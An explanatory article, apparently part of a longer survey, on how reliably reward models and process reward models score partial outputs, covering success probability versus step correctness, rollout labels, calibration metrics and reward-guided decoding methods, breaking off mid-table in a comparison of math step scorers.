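# How reliable reward models are when they score unfinished outputs

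## What it means to score an unfinished output

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to score the quality of an output. Developers use reward models to choose among several answers from a language model or several pictures from an image generator, and to train those generators. Most reward models learned from finished outputs, such as complete replies, solved problems and final images. But language models write one word-piece (a token) at a time, and image generators refine a picture over many steps, so a reward model can be asked to score an output long before it is finished. An early score can save computation or give more detailed feedback. How far to trust it depends on what it is meant to measure, which researchers have defined in two different ways, often under the same name.

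### The models involved

The model that produces the output is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model from Alibaba, is the policy when it writes a solution to a competition problem. The part of the solution it has written so far is called the prefix.

A common recipe for a reward model starts from a language model, swaps the layer that predicts the next token for one that outputs a single number, and trains the result on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. The loss for each pair is

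−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ),

where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

Unlike a reward model, a judge model is a general-purpose model that is given written instructions to grade something and has no special training for it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge by prompting it to check mathematical solutions step by step. "Scorer" here means either kind of model.

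Reward models also differ in how much they grade at once. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a complete response (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*). For example, an ORM might read a whole solution and predict whether the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Zhang's team released one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

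An outcome reward model will return a score for half a solution, but the usual training never fits its scores for unfinished outputs. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that the standard loss uses only the model's output at the last token of a reply and discards its output at every earlier position.

### What people do with mid-way scores

One use of a score on an unfinished output is to steer what the policy writes next. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which the policy writes a short segment and an ordinary reward model scores the reply so far. The method always keeps the segment if the score is above a moving threshold. Otherwise, the probability of keeping it shrinks exponentially with the shortfall. After a rejection, the policy writes a new segment from the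 same place.

Scores for unfinished outputs can also be used to drop weak candidates early. Best-of-N, the simplest way to spend extra computation on a problem, generates N finished candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no scores partway through, but it generates every bad candidate to the end. Beam search drops candidates during generation. With 8 partial solutions and 8 possible next steps for each, a PRM scores 64 extended prefixes and the search keeps the best 8. It spends no more tokens on the other 56, so how they would have ended remains unknown.

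Mid-way scores can also serve as rewards for training the policy. A reward given only at the end of a long solution doesn't show which part led to it. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, score the prefix before and after each new segment and use the difference as that segment's reward.

### Correctness so far and success probability

A mid-way score may measure correctness so far, meaning whether the prefix already contains an error, regardless of what comes later. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) formally defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. It labels the whole prefix as erroneous, because later steps inherit the mistake and it becomes unclear what it would mean for those steps to be correct. Every extension of an erroneous prefix is therefore erroneous too. Correctness so far can change only once,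 from correct to incorrect, so a scorer that measures it is in effect detecting the first error.

The other is success probability: the chance that a given policy, continuing from this prefix, ends with a good result. In the more general form that also covers graded rewards,

V(prefix) = the expected final reward when a stated policy continues from the prefix.

If the final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V is the probability of a right answer. V is the value function of reinforcement learning, and it applies to other kinds of output with little change. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses it for agents, which are programs in which a language model takes a series of actions towards a goal. It scores each action by the expected success of what follows. For chat replies, Nikulkov defines the ideal mid-way score as the expected final reward given the reply so far, and adds that this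 is an expected outcome, not the intrinsic quality of the prefix. Unlike correctness so far, V can fall and recover many times in one run.

The policy must be stated because an unfinished output's score depends on which policy completes it. Suppose the problem is to count the integers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. Prefix A sorts the integers by their last digit and treats each digit separately. Everything in it is true, but the method is long and the policy tends to make mistakes along the way, so it reaches the right answer, 467, in only 30% of continuations. Prefix B sets up a shorter method, which adds the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 and subtracts the multiples of 15, but it miscounts the multiples of 3 as 334 instead of 333. The policy usually rechecks that figure before adding up, and it reaches the right answer in 60% of continuations.

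| | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct so far? | yes | no |
| V under the original policy | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| V under a stronger policy | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| V under a weaker policy that seldom rechecks | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A ranks first on correctness so far, but B ranks first on success probability under the original policy. A stronger policy handles the long method better, which raises both probabilities and, in this example, moves A ahead of B. A weaker policy lowers both. The correctness row is the same for every policy because correctness depends only on what has already been written.

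Both rankings are valid, but for different purposes. B is the better choice if the original policy will continue the prefix. But showing a student where a solution went wrong requires knowing that B contains an error, and the 60% chance of repair doesn't help identify it.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in passing that "PRM" sometimes means a model of step correctness and sometimes a model of eventual success. Two PRMs can therefore give the same prefix different scores without either being wrong. Because the term has both meanings, Liu's survey sorts PRM training labels into "correctness" and "value" labels. Zhang's team would keep the name PRM for models that judge the current step and call the others value models.

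Researchers also disagree about which quantity is worth estimating. Zhou, Cao and Ye argue that correctness is only an indirect proxy for what matters, since a valid step may leave the rest of the solution brittle and an incomplete one may contain the key idea. Their argument is persuasive for search, but less so for checking reasoning. These experiments usually define success as a matching final answer, so a prefix that reliably leads to the right answer through bad reasoning has a high V. Zhang's team found policies that reached correct answers through flawed steps.

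### One score, many policies

A scorer normally takes the problem and the prefix as input, but not the policy that will continue the prefix. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that the chance of success depends on the model and how it generates text, neither of which is an input to a PRM. Such a scorer must give prefix A a single number, which cannot be right for three policies at once.

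Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, turn this into an identity. Write V₁ for success probability under the policy that supplied the training labels, and V₂ for success probability under the policy now in use. Then

score − V₂ = (score − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂).

The first bracket is the scorer's own error, which better data or training could reduce. The second is the gap between the two policies, which remains however well the scorer fits its labels. For example, a scorer that has learned the stronger policy's success rates perfectly gives prefix A a score of 0.90, which is 0.60 too high for the original policy. Labels often come from a stronger policy than the one in use, which is one reason PRMs tend to overestimate success. When the score is used to train the policy, the gap also changes, because each update changes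 the policy that continues the prefix.

How much harm this does depends on how closely different policies agree. Zhou and colleagues measured this agreement in a group of small "student" models using gain, which is a student's success probability with the prefix minus its success probability from scratch. If the original policy solves the counting problem half the time unaided, prefix A has a gain of −0.20 and prefix B a gain of +0.10. Subtracting the baseline matters because almost any prefix has a high V on an easy problem. Averaged over many prefixes at the same position, the students' gains rose and fell together. On individual prefixes the agreement was only moderate, though it was better between students of similar ability. A prefix that reveals the strategy may help a weak solver much more than a strong one that would have found it anyway. So a score learned from one policy carries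 some information about another, but it is a better guide to the general trend than to the individual prefixes that search has to choose between.

### Estimating success probability with rollouts

Nobody can observe V directly, so researchers usually estimate it from rollouts, which are completions of the prefix by the policy. If the policy produces K rollouts and k of them succeed, the estimate of V is k/K. Researchers use the same procedure to produce training labels for many PRMs and the "true" success rates against which they test them, so its errors can affect both training and evaluation.

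For independent rollouts the estimate is right on average, and *The Critical Horizon* (2026) gives its variance as V(1 − V)/K. Zhang's team ran 8 completions per step, so the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, at V = 0.5, where the variance is largest. By the binomial distribution, a prefix with that true success probability will produce an estimate of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, in 29% of cases. Prefixes A and B, whose true values under the original policy differ by 0.30, would be ranked correctly 84% of the time, tied 9% of the time and ranked in the wrong order 7% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. *The Critical Horizon* also notes that rollouts from the same starting point tend to resemble one another, so each additional one reduces the error less than the formula implies.

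Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, object to training a PRM on k/K as if it were the true value, since repeating the same procedure could give a different k. Their PRM outputs a distribution over V, with a centre and a width. The training loss depends on how probable the observed count was under that distribution, so it penalises a confident prediction far from the observed ratio heavily and an equally distant but less confident one less.

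Many PRMs learn from hard labels, which are cruder than soft ones. If k of K rollouts from a prefix succeed, the soft label is k/K, while the hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. With 8 rollouts, a prefix with V = 0.10 gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Prefix B gets it more than 99.9% of the time, even though it contains a slip. As a measure of correctness so far, the hard label is therefore lenient towards any policy that repairs its own mistakes.

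In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how lenient hard labels are by comparing them with human judgements of each step in PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across the seven policies used to produce the rollouts. Some wrong steps got a positive label because the policy later corrected itself, and some right steps got a negative one because it failed later on. Xie and colleagues then used a judge model to find rollouts that reached the right answer by explicitly revising the step in question, and counted those as failures. For one general 7-billion-parameter policy, this raised agreement from 61.0% to 68.2% with a small judge and to 71.0% with a larger one. Self-correction therefore explains part of the mismatch, but much of it remains.

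More rollouts would not close the gap between V and correctness, because they only reduce the sampling noise around V. They make hard labels worse in one respect, since any prefix with even a small chance of repair will succeed once given enough attempts, and one success is enough for a positive label. *SCAN* (2025) accurately describes the resulting PRM as estimating the completing model's potential to reach the answer from the current step. Xie and colleagues call the disagreement label noise, which is fair if the aim is to find errors. But if the aim is to estimate the completing model's chance of success, a rollout that recovers from an error is valid evidence.

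The method used to label training solutions affects how well a PRM finds errors. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with a judge model that checked each step, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They tested both PRMs on ProcessBench, where a model must locate the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them. The PRM trained on judge labels scored 46.5, and the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1. When the two PRMs had to pick the best of eight finished solutions, the one trained on rollout labels did slightly better, with 65.9% accuracy against 65.3%. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the ProcessBench gap is large enough to matter, and it came from changing only the labels.

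### Ranking accuracy, correlation and calibration

Three kinds of measurement recur in tests of mid-way scores, and a scorer can do well on one and badly on another.

Ranking accuracy is the share of candidate pairs that a scorer puts in the right order, with 0.5 as chance. Nikulkov uses a version in which the model sees only the first half of each of two replies and must pick the better reply. Some errors are unavoidable at this point because the outcome also depends on how each reply continues. Suppose the original policy finishes A and B once each, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and we set aside the cases where both succeed or both fail. B wins with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and A wins with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. A scorer with perfect knowledge of V would always choose B and would be right in 0.42/0.54, or 78%, of the decided cases. A midway accuracy of 78% could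 therefore come from a mediocre scorer or a perfect one, depending on how much the outcome still depends on the rest of the output.

Correlation between mid-way and final score measures how closely a scorer's scores for prefixes move with its scores for the finished outputs. The usual statistic is Pearson's coefficient, the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which runs from −1 to 1. Li, Wang and colleagues report it for segments of chat replies. It needs no rollouts or human labels, but it compares a scorer only with itself, so a reward model that favours long words both half-way through and at the end can still get a high correlation. Correlation across many prompts can also be high merely because some prompts get better replies than others, which does not help with choosing between two replies to the same prompt.

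Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among prefixes with a score of 0.7, about 70% should end well. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar value and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | average prediction in bin b − success rate in bin b |,

where n_b is the number of prefixes in bin b and n is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the prediction p and the outcome y:

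Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower values are better for both measures. As an example, three scorers rate ten prefixes, of which five look promising and five look poor. Four of the promising prefixes and one of the poor ones end in success. Ranking accuracy compares each success with each failure and counts a tie as half.

| Scorer | Score for promising prefixes | Score for poor prefixes | Ranking accuracy | ECE | Brier |
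|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The overconfident scorer ranks the prefixes exactly as well as the calibrated one. Park and colleagues explain that any order-preserving transformation of the true success probability keeps the ranking but changes the calibration. The constant scorer always predicts the average success rate, so it is useless for choosing between prefixes. Its ECE is still zero, because all ten prefixes fall into one bin whose average prediction is correct. The Brier score does distinguish it from the calibrated scorer, although even the calibrated scorer's Brier score is above zero because individual outcomes remain uncertain.

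When researchers replace y with a rollout estimate, noise in the rollouts also contributes to the Brier score. Even a scorer that gave the exact success probability V for every prefix would have an average squared error of V(1 − V)/8 against estimates from eight rollouts, or about 0.03 when V is near one half.

Best-of-N and beam search only compare candidates, so they can work with a poorly calibrated scorer, but deciding how many continuations to sample requires well-calibrated probabilities. Park and colleagues give the number of continuations needed for at least one success with probability C as log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the success probability of each. For prefix A under the original policy, p = 0.30, so a 99% chance of success takes 13 continuations. If a scorer estimated p at 0.80, the formula would give 3 continuations, and the true chance that at least one succeeds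 would be 66%.

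## Chat reward models reading half-written replies

Several methods use ordinary chat reward models to steer a reply while a language model is still generating it. These reward models are usually trained only on finished replies, so the reliability of their early scores has to be measured. Published correlations between early and final scores range from strong to almost zero. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers compared.

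### How finished-reply models came to guide decoding

The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a method published in 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into ratings. Under this model, a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). If a reward model scores the preferred reply 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the predicted probability is σ(1.5) = 0.82 and the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70.

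Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, examined what happens when such a model scores the text after every token. An early method of this kind was ARGS, which Khanov, Burapacheep and Li published in 2024. At each step, ARGS takes the k tokens that the policy considers most probable, appends each one to the prefix and computes

log π(token | prompt, prefix) + β · r(prompt, prefix + token),

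where π is the policy's probability and β sets the strength of the guidance. The method then picks the token with the highest total, or samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the resulting prefixes score 1 and 2, and β is 1. The weights are 0.6 × e¹ = 1.63 and 0.4 × e² = 2.96, so the second token's probability rises from 40% to 64%.

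ARGS is attractive because the policy needs no further training and a small reward model can guide a much larger policy. But ARGS has to call the reward model very often. Li and colleagues counted 5,120 calls for one 128-token reply, compared with about 39 for their own method, which scores whole segments.

ARGS also approximates the usual sampling target, in which a whole reply's probability is proportional to π(reply) × exp(β · r(reply)). This target balances a high reward against staying close to the original policy. Sampling the next token exactly would require averaging exp(β · r(whole reply)) over every way the policy might finish. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with the remaining length, so ARGS uses exp(β · r(prefix)) instead. This works only if the prefix's score reflects how good the finished reply is likely to be.

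### What the loss leaves open

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on full replies and still give any score to a partial one. They write a reply's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens, so a partial reply's score is the running total up to that point. Training constrains the final total but not how it is divided among the tokens. For a ten-token reply with a score of 5, the loss is the same whether the score rises by 0.5 at every token, stays at zero for nine tokens and rises by 5 at the last, or falls by 3 at each of the first nine and rises by 32 at the last.

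The paper's example is a reward model that gives zero to every prefix and the full reward at the last token. In the two-token choice above, both prefixes would score 0, so both weights would be multiplied by e⁰ = 1 and the probabilities would stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The same happens at every position until the last, where guidance can change only the final token. The system runs the reward model throughout but produces almost exactly the text that the policy would have written alone. Other solutions are worse, since a model could give its highest prefix scores to openings that usually end badly and still rank finished replies perfectly.

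The theorem describes what training permits, but trained networks need not behave this way. The same weights process long and short texts, and half a reply often looks like a short finished one, so a network will probably score a prefix roughly as if the reply had stopped there. That score is far from arbitrary, but it can differ a lot from the expected final reward.

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence and called partial scores "chaotic". In one reply about estimating variance, the score fell by 6.13 at the sentence announcing a formula, then rose by 4.12 two lines later, when the reply began to define the symbols. The score may have fallen because a reply that stopped just before its formula would be poor, but this does not explain why the bare line "Example:" raised the score by 3.05 in another reply.

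Rashid and colleagues also tested a trained reward model directly. They took 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts, left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the time at the three shorter lengths, which is what arbitrary scores would produce. But there were only ten pairs at each length before ties were removed, so a single pair could move a figure by ten points or more. Rashid and colleagues also acknowledge that people find incomplete texts hard to compare.

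### Measurements that seem to conflict

Larger tests mostly measure whether a model's early score predicts its own final score. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled five replies per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used the reward model ArmoRM to score both the first 100 tokens and the whole reply. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) used HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which people marked the more helpful or harmless reply. It divided replies of up to 128 tokens into 32-token blocks and scored the text so far after each block.

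Li and colleagues argue that where a reply is cut matters most. Their method ends a segment where the policy's uncertainty about the next token becomes high, since uncertainty tends to be lower within a phrase than at the start of a new one. On HH-RLHF, scores at these breaks tracked final scores more closely than scores at fixed-length cuts did. Qiu and colleagues tried the same kind of break with the same 7-billion-parameter reward model and found very little correlation between partial and final scores.

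In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured ranking accuracy. They took pairs of HH-RLHF replies to the same prompt, cut both to the same length and counted how often the preferred reply's prefix scored higher.

| Study | Prefix | Compared with | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | first 100 tokens | final score | many, pooled | correlation 0.81 |
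| Quamar and colleagues | first 32 tokens; first 96 | final score | 50, pooling not stated | correlation 0.51; 0.97 |
| Li and colleagues | up to an uncertain token | final score | many, apparently pooled | strong correlation, shown only in graphs |
| Qiu and colleagues | first third, or last uncertain token before it | final score | one | "barely any correlation" |
| Xie and colleagues | first 5 tokens; first 50 | preference between full replies | many, ranked within each prompt | 57% correct; 60% |

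### Why all of these results can hold

A prefix is part of the whole reply, so its score should correlate somewhat with the full reply's score even if the reward model cannot predict the rest. Suppose a reward model simply added up independent and equally variable contributions from four blocks. The first block's score would not help predict the other three, but its correlation with the total would still be √(1/4), or 0.50. For the first three blocks together, the correlation would be √(3/4), or 0.87. Real reward models do not add up scores so neatly, but the correlation of 0.51 that Quamar and colleagues found after the first of four blocks is almost exactly what this calculation gives, while their 0.97 after the third is higher.

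Short replies raise the correlation further. As Wang and colleagues note, a reply of under 100 tokens is identical to its 100-token prefix, so its two scores are equal. If three in ten replies were that short, and short and long replies had the same average score and spread, a correlation of 0.73 among the long replies would produce 0.81 overall.

Pooling replies to different prompts can also produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose some prompts get higher scores than others at both stages, while the differences between replies to the same prompt are random and unrelated across stages. If the variance between prompts is four times the variance within them, the pooled correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. A correlation of 0.81 could therefore come from a good ranker or from one no better than chance. Qiu and colleagues used a single prompt, which removed the differences between prompts,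 and the correlation nearly vanished. One prompt is too few to generalise from, but comparing replies to the same prompt is the right kind of test for a search method.

The result from Xie and colleagues is the most useful of the five for judging a search method, because it covers many prompts and compares replies to the same prompt. An accuracy of 57% to 60% is low but better than chance. It may understate the models' ability, since the measure counts a pair with identical openings as a failure. Five tokens are also too few for any scorer to do very well.

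Li and colleagues also conclude that an ordinary reward model approximates V, the expected final reward, at their chosen breaks. Their own data count against taking this literally, because scores rise on average as a prefix gets longer. When the policy writes its own replies, the average of the true V equals the average final reward at every length, so the early scores must be too low on average. This does no harm when all the candidates have the same length, but it would distort a fixed acceptance threshold, so Li and colleagues raise theirs as the reply grows. Full stops also make usable breaks. When they cut there instead of choosing breaks by uncertainty, GPT-4's average rating of the replies was slightly higher, at 7.80 against 7.66 out of 10, but the policy had to run about 55% more often.

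Tests of search methods give mixed results too. Qiu and colleagues generated 128 candidates in four stages. After each of the first three stages, they used an ordinary reward model to score the prefixes, kept the best quarter and generated four continuations of each. GPT-4 preferred the result to best-of-128 in 50.5% to 53.0% of comparisons, depending on the maximum length. The standard errors were about 2.9 points, so the search showed no clear gain for the same number of generated tokens.

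Quamar and colleagues did better by choosing the best candidate for each 32-token block and generating more candidates for the early blocks. On HH-RLHF, their method beat best-of-30 for all eight policies they tried. With Llama-3.1-8B, it won 78.0% of comparisons against unguided replies, while best-of-30 won 68.7%. This is surprising at first because the method does most of its selection early, when the score is least predictive. One likely reason is that the judge assessed only harmlessness. The first few words of a reply often reveal a refusal, but not the quality of a long explanation.

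### Training on prefixes

The most direct remedy is to include unfinished replies in the training data, much as image researchers train some scorers on noisy intermediate pictures. Rashid and colleagues cut both replies in a preference pair to the same length, give each prefix the label of its full reply, and train on the shortened pairs with the same loss as before.

They prove in a lemma that, for an ideal model trained this way on unlimited data, σ of the score difference between two prefixes would equal the probability that the first belongs to the reply people preferred. The score would then no longer be arbitrary, but it would reflect how the writers of the training replies tended to continue, not how the current policy does. The lemma also assumes that one number per prefix can reproduce all the win rates, which is not guaranteed. If X beats Y 75% of the time and Y beats Z 75% of the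 time, the Bradley-Terry form implies that X beats Z 90% of the time, even if the actual rate differs.

An inherited label may not reflect which prefix is better, since the worse reply may have had the better opening. Xie and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as stand-ins for people, which prefix was better. The inherited labels agreed with these judgements less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. If the aim is to predict which full reply wins, the disagreements are not errors, and they average out with enough data. But with limited data, the labels on very short prefixes carry little signal, and a model can learn accidental patterns from them.

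Another approach is to predict the final reward. RAD (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a squared-error loss to train a model to score every prefix close to the full reply's score. The average minimises squared error, so an ideal model would learn the expected final reward given the prefix. Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2024) also learns from full-reply scores, but it uses rollouts from the policy that it will guide. This matches the scores to the right policy, but requires new rollouts and new training whenever the policy changes.

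Training on truncated pairs can rank prefixes differently from regression. Suppose prefix C always leads to a reply worth 2, while prefix D leads to a reply worth 3 in 60% of cases and −5 in the other 40%. If people always prefer the reply with the higher value, D wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model trained on truncated pairs scores D log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above C. A model trained by regression gives C a score of 2 and D a score of −0.2. A developer who wants to avoid occasional terrible replies should therefore prefer regression.

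Rashid and colleagues compared several of these methods by scoring 100 finished replies per task with a separate reward model. Their method normally samples the next token, but they also ran a greedy version that always takes the top-scoring token, as ARGS did in their tests.

| Average reward | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
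| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Truncated pairs, greedy | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| Truncated pairs, sampled | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The greedy row is the fairest comparison with ARGS, because the main difference is how the reward model was trained. Training on truncated pairs raised the average by 0.49 on summaries and 0.20 on UltraFeedback, but did not raise it on dialogue. The sampled version had a small lead over ARGS on dialogue, but it was not statistically significant. ARGS did better than no guidance on all three tasks, and much better on summaries, so its prefix scores must have contained useful information even though its reward model was not trained to score prefixes.

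Controlled decoding did worse than ARGS every time, even though it aims at a better-defined quantity. This is weak evidence against it, since the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Best-of-10 was far ahead on the two dialogue tasks, but it takes much more computation. Rashid and colleagues estimate that guiding Llama-2-7B with their small reward model adds about 47% to the computation per token, while best-of-10 adds 900%.

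### Filtering the inherited labels

Xie and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of truncated pairs while removing their worst labels. Their method, SP-PRM, turns an ordinary reward model into one that scores prefixes, and it aims to meet two conditions. The first, score consistency, requires that if one full reply scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. Xie and colleagues prove that with such a scorer, a search that always takes the highest-scoring next piece finds the best full reply.

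Strict score consistency is rarely possible, however, because a good opening can be followed by a bad ending. Suppose one opening can lead to a final score of 10 or 1, and another leads to 5. Consistency requires the first opening to score at least as high as the second because 10 beats 5, but no higher because 5 beats 1. The two openings must therefore tie, and the search can then choose the wrong one. In practice, training on truncated pairs can only approximate strict consistency.

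The second condition, preference consistency, is that the score should also agree with what people think of the prefix itself. To approximate this without new human labels, SP-PRM passes each truncated pair to a second, ordinary reward model. If this reference model scores the rejected reply's prefix as high or higher, SP-PRM discards the pair. Otherwise the pair gets a weight of 1/H, where H is the entropy of the reference model's implied preference:

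p = σ(score gap), H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

A pair with a gap of 4 gets nearly eight times the weight of a pair with a gap close to zero, so training relies mostly on prefix pairs that the reference model scores far apart. This is somewhat circular, because the reference model was trained on full replies and its scores now determine which prefixes count as reliable. Xie and colleagues justify this by reporting that such models' preferences matched those of GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 on more than 65% of prefix pairs at every length tested. The weighting therefore pushes the scorer towards judging how good an opening looks, which can differ from how good the finished reply will be.

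On HH-RLHF, the team added SP-PRM to four methods that score prefixes, each with two policies. In all eight cases, GPT-4 judged a larger share of comparisons a win or tie against the unguided policy, with gains of 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. The smallest gain, from 56.3% to 57.0%, was for ARGS with a 3-billion-parameter policy. The largest, from 68.0% to 74.3%, was for a search that was already working well.

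### Scores from a tuned policy

Qiu and colleagues replaced the reward model with a policy tuned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each token, they compute the log ratio of its probability under the tuned policy to that under the original policy. The prefix's score is a weighted sum of these values, with less weight on later tokens.

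DPO also learns from full replies, but its scores are more constrained than an ordinary reward model's because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. The probabilities of whole replies therefore determine the probability of every prefix. In the ideal case, an unweighted sum of the logarithms measures how much the prefix has changed the expected outcome, while also accounting for staying close to the original policy. The weighting that Qiu and colleagues added has no such derivation and made little difference in their tests, where the win rate was 62.1% with it and 61.5% without it.

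With this score, their four-stage search beat best-of-128 in 63.6% of comparisons when replies could run to 192 tokens, and in 62.2% at 384 tokens. The same search with an ordinary reward model won 50.5% and 51.7%. Better scoring of prefixes does not explain all of the gain. When Qiu and colleagues used an unweighted DPO score only to pick among 128 finished replies, it won 64.9% of comparisons at 192 tokens, about as many as the full search. At 384 tokens it won only 51.3%, so the search did help at that length. At 768 tokens the search itself won only 51.3%, although it won 58.2% with a second DPO model.

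Li and colleagues kept the ordinary reward model and changed where they cut the text. On HH-RLHF, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, they report an average GPT-4 rating of 6.28 for their method and 6.05 for TreeBoN. Qiu and colleagues report that TreeBoN did better on another set of prompts, winning 63.2% of comparisons with best-of-16 at 192 tokens, while the method of Li and colleagues won 51.0%. Each team ran the other's method in its own set-up, so these results do not show whether a better score or a better place to cut helps more.

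## Step scorers in mathematics and their overconfidence

Unlike ordinary chat reward models, the process reward models (PRMs) used in mathematics learn from a label at every step of a solution, so training shapes their scores for unfinished solutions. PRMs often rank partial solutions well enough to improve search. But developers also read the scores as probabilities of success, and they are usually too high, sometimes by an average of 50 percentage points or more. This is partly because different kinds of step label measure different things.

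### Where step labels come from

The best-known early collection of step labels is PRM800K, for which people marked about 800,000 steps in roughly 75,000 solutions. Math-Shepherd, a later project, used rollouts instead of people. A 7-billion-parameter model completed each solution from each step, and the label recorded whether the completions reached the right answer. This produced about 4 million labels. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the labeling took 35.6 million completions, assuming ten steps per solution and eight completions per step.

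For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Zhang's team labelled solutions using both rollouts and a judge model, and kept only those where the two agreed on the location of the first error.

An example problem from Zhou and colleagues shows how these labels can differ. Margaret has 100 teacups and has held 24 tea parties with two guests each, using a new cup for each guest and one for herself. How many parties with three guests would use up the rest? The first parties took 72 cups, which leaves 28, enough for seven parties at four cups each. Suppose a solution miscalculates 24 × 3 as 74. That leaves 26 cups, or 6.5 parties, which makes no sense, so the policy often corrects the multiplication. Say that 6 of 8 rollouts from this step end with the right answer, and that the same policy solves the problem from scratch 7 times out of 8.

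| Source of label | What the label measures | Label for the step with the slip |
|---|---|---|
| Human marking (PRM800K) | whether the step is correct | wrong |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | whether the completing model can still reach the answer | 0.75 as a soft label, 1 as a hard label |
| Agreement (Qwen's PRM) | whether rollouts and a judge both find an error here | none, since the filter removes the solution |
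| Gain | how much the prefix changes the chance of success | 0.75 − 0.875 = −0.125 |

As the earlier comparison with PRM800K showed, rollouts give some wrong steps good labels and some correct steps bad ones. Correct steps are most likely to get bad labels on hard problems. If the policy succeeds from a correct prefix only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight rollouts fail and the step gets a label of zero.

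Agreement filtering removes many cases of both kinds, which gives cleaner labels for finding errors. But it also removes many correct openings to hard problems, from which a PRM could learn that a flawless start often ends in failure. Losing these examples probably makes Qwen's PRM more overconfident on hard problems.

### Scoring a prefix by how much it helps

Zhou and colleagues used gain to train a scorer they call a Prefix Utility Model (PUM). They collected 20,000 solutions from seven models and cut them at six points between 10% and 90% of their length. Six small student models then each completed every prefix eight times. The team calculated each student's gain, rescaled it so that students with large swings did not dominate, and averaged the results.

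These averages determined the labels for 280,000 pairs of prefixes. Some pairs contain two prefixes of the same solution, and others contain prefixes of nearly equal length from different solutions to the same problem. If two prefixes had almost equal averages, the team labeled the pair a tie when the students mostly agreed and discarded it otherwise. Training used the same pairwise loss as an ordinary reward model, with a target of 0.5 for ties.

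The team then compared PUM with three other scorers in beam search, all built on the same 4-billion-parameter base model. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B solved the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, as the number of candidates at each stage grew.

| Scorer | What it learned | 4 candidates | 8 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | Math-Shepherd's step labels | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
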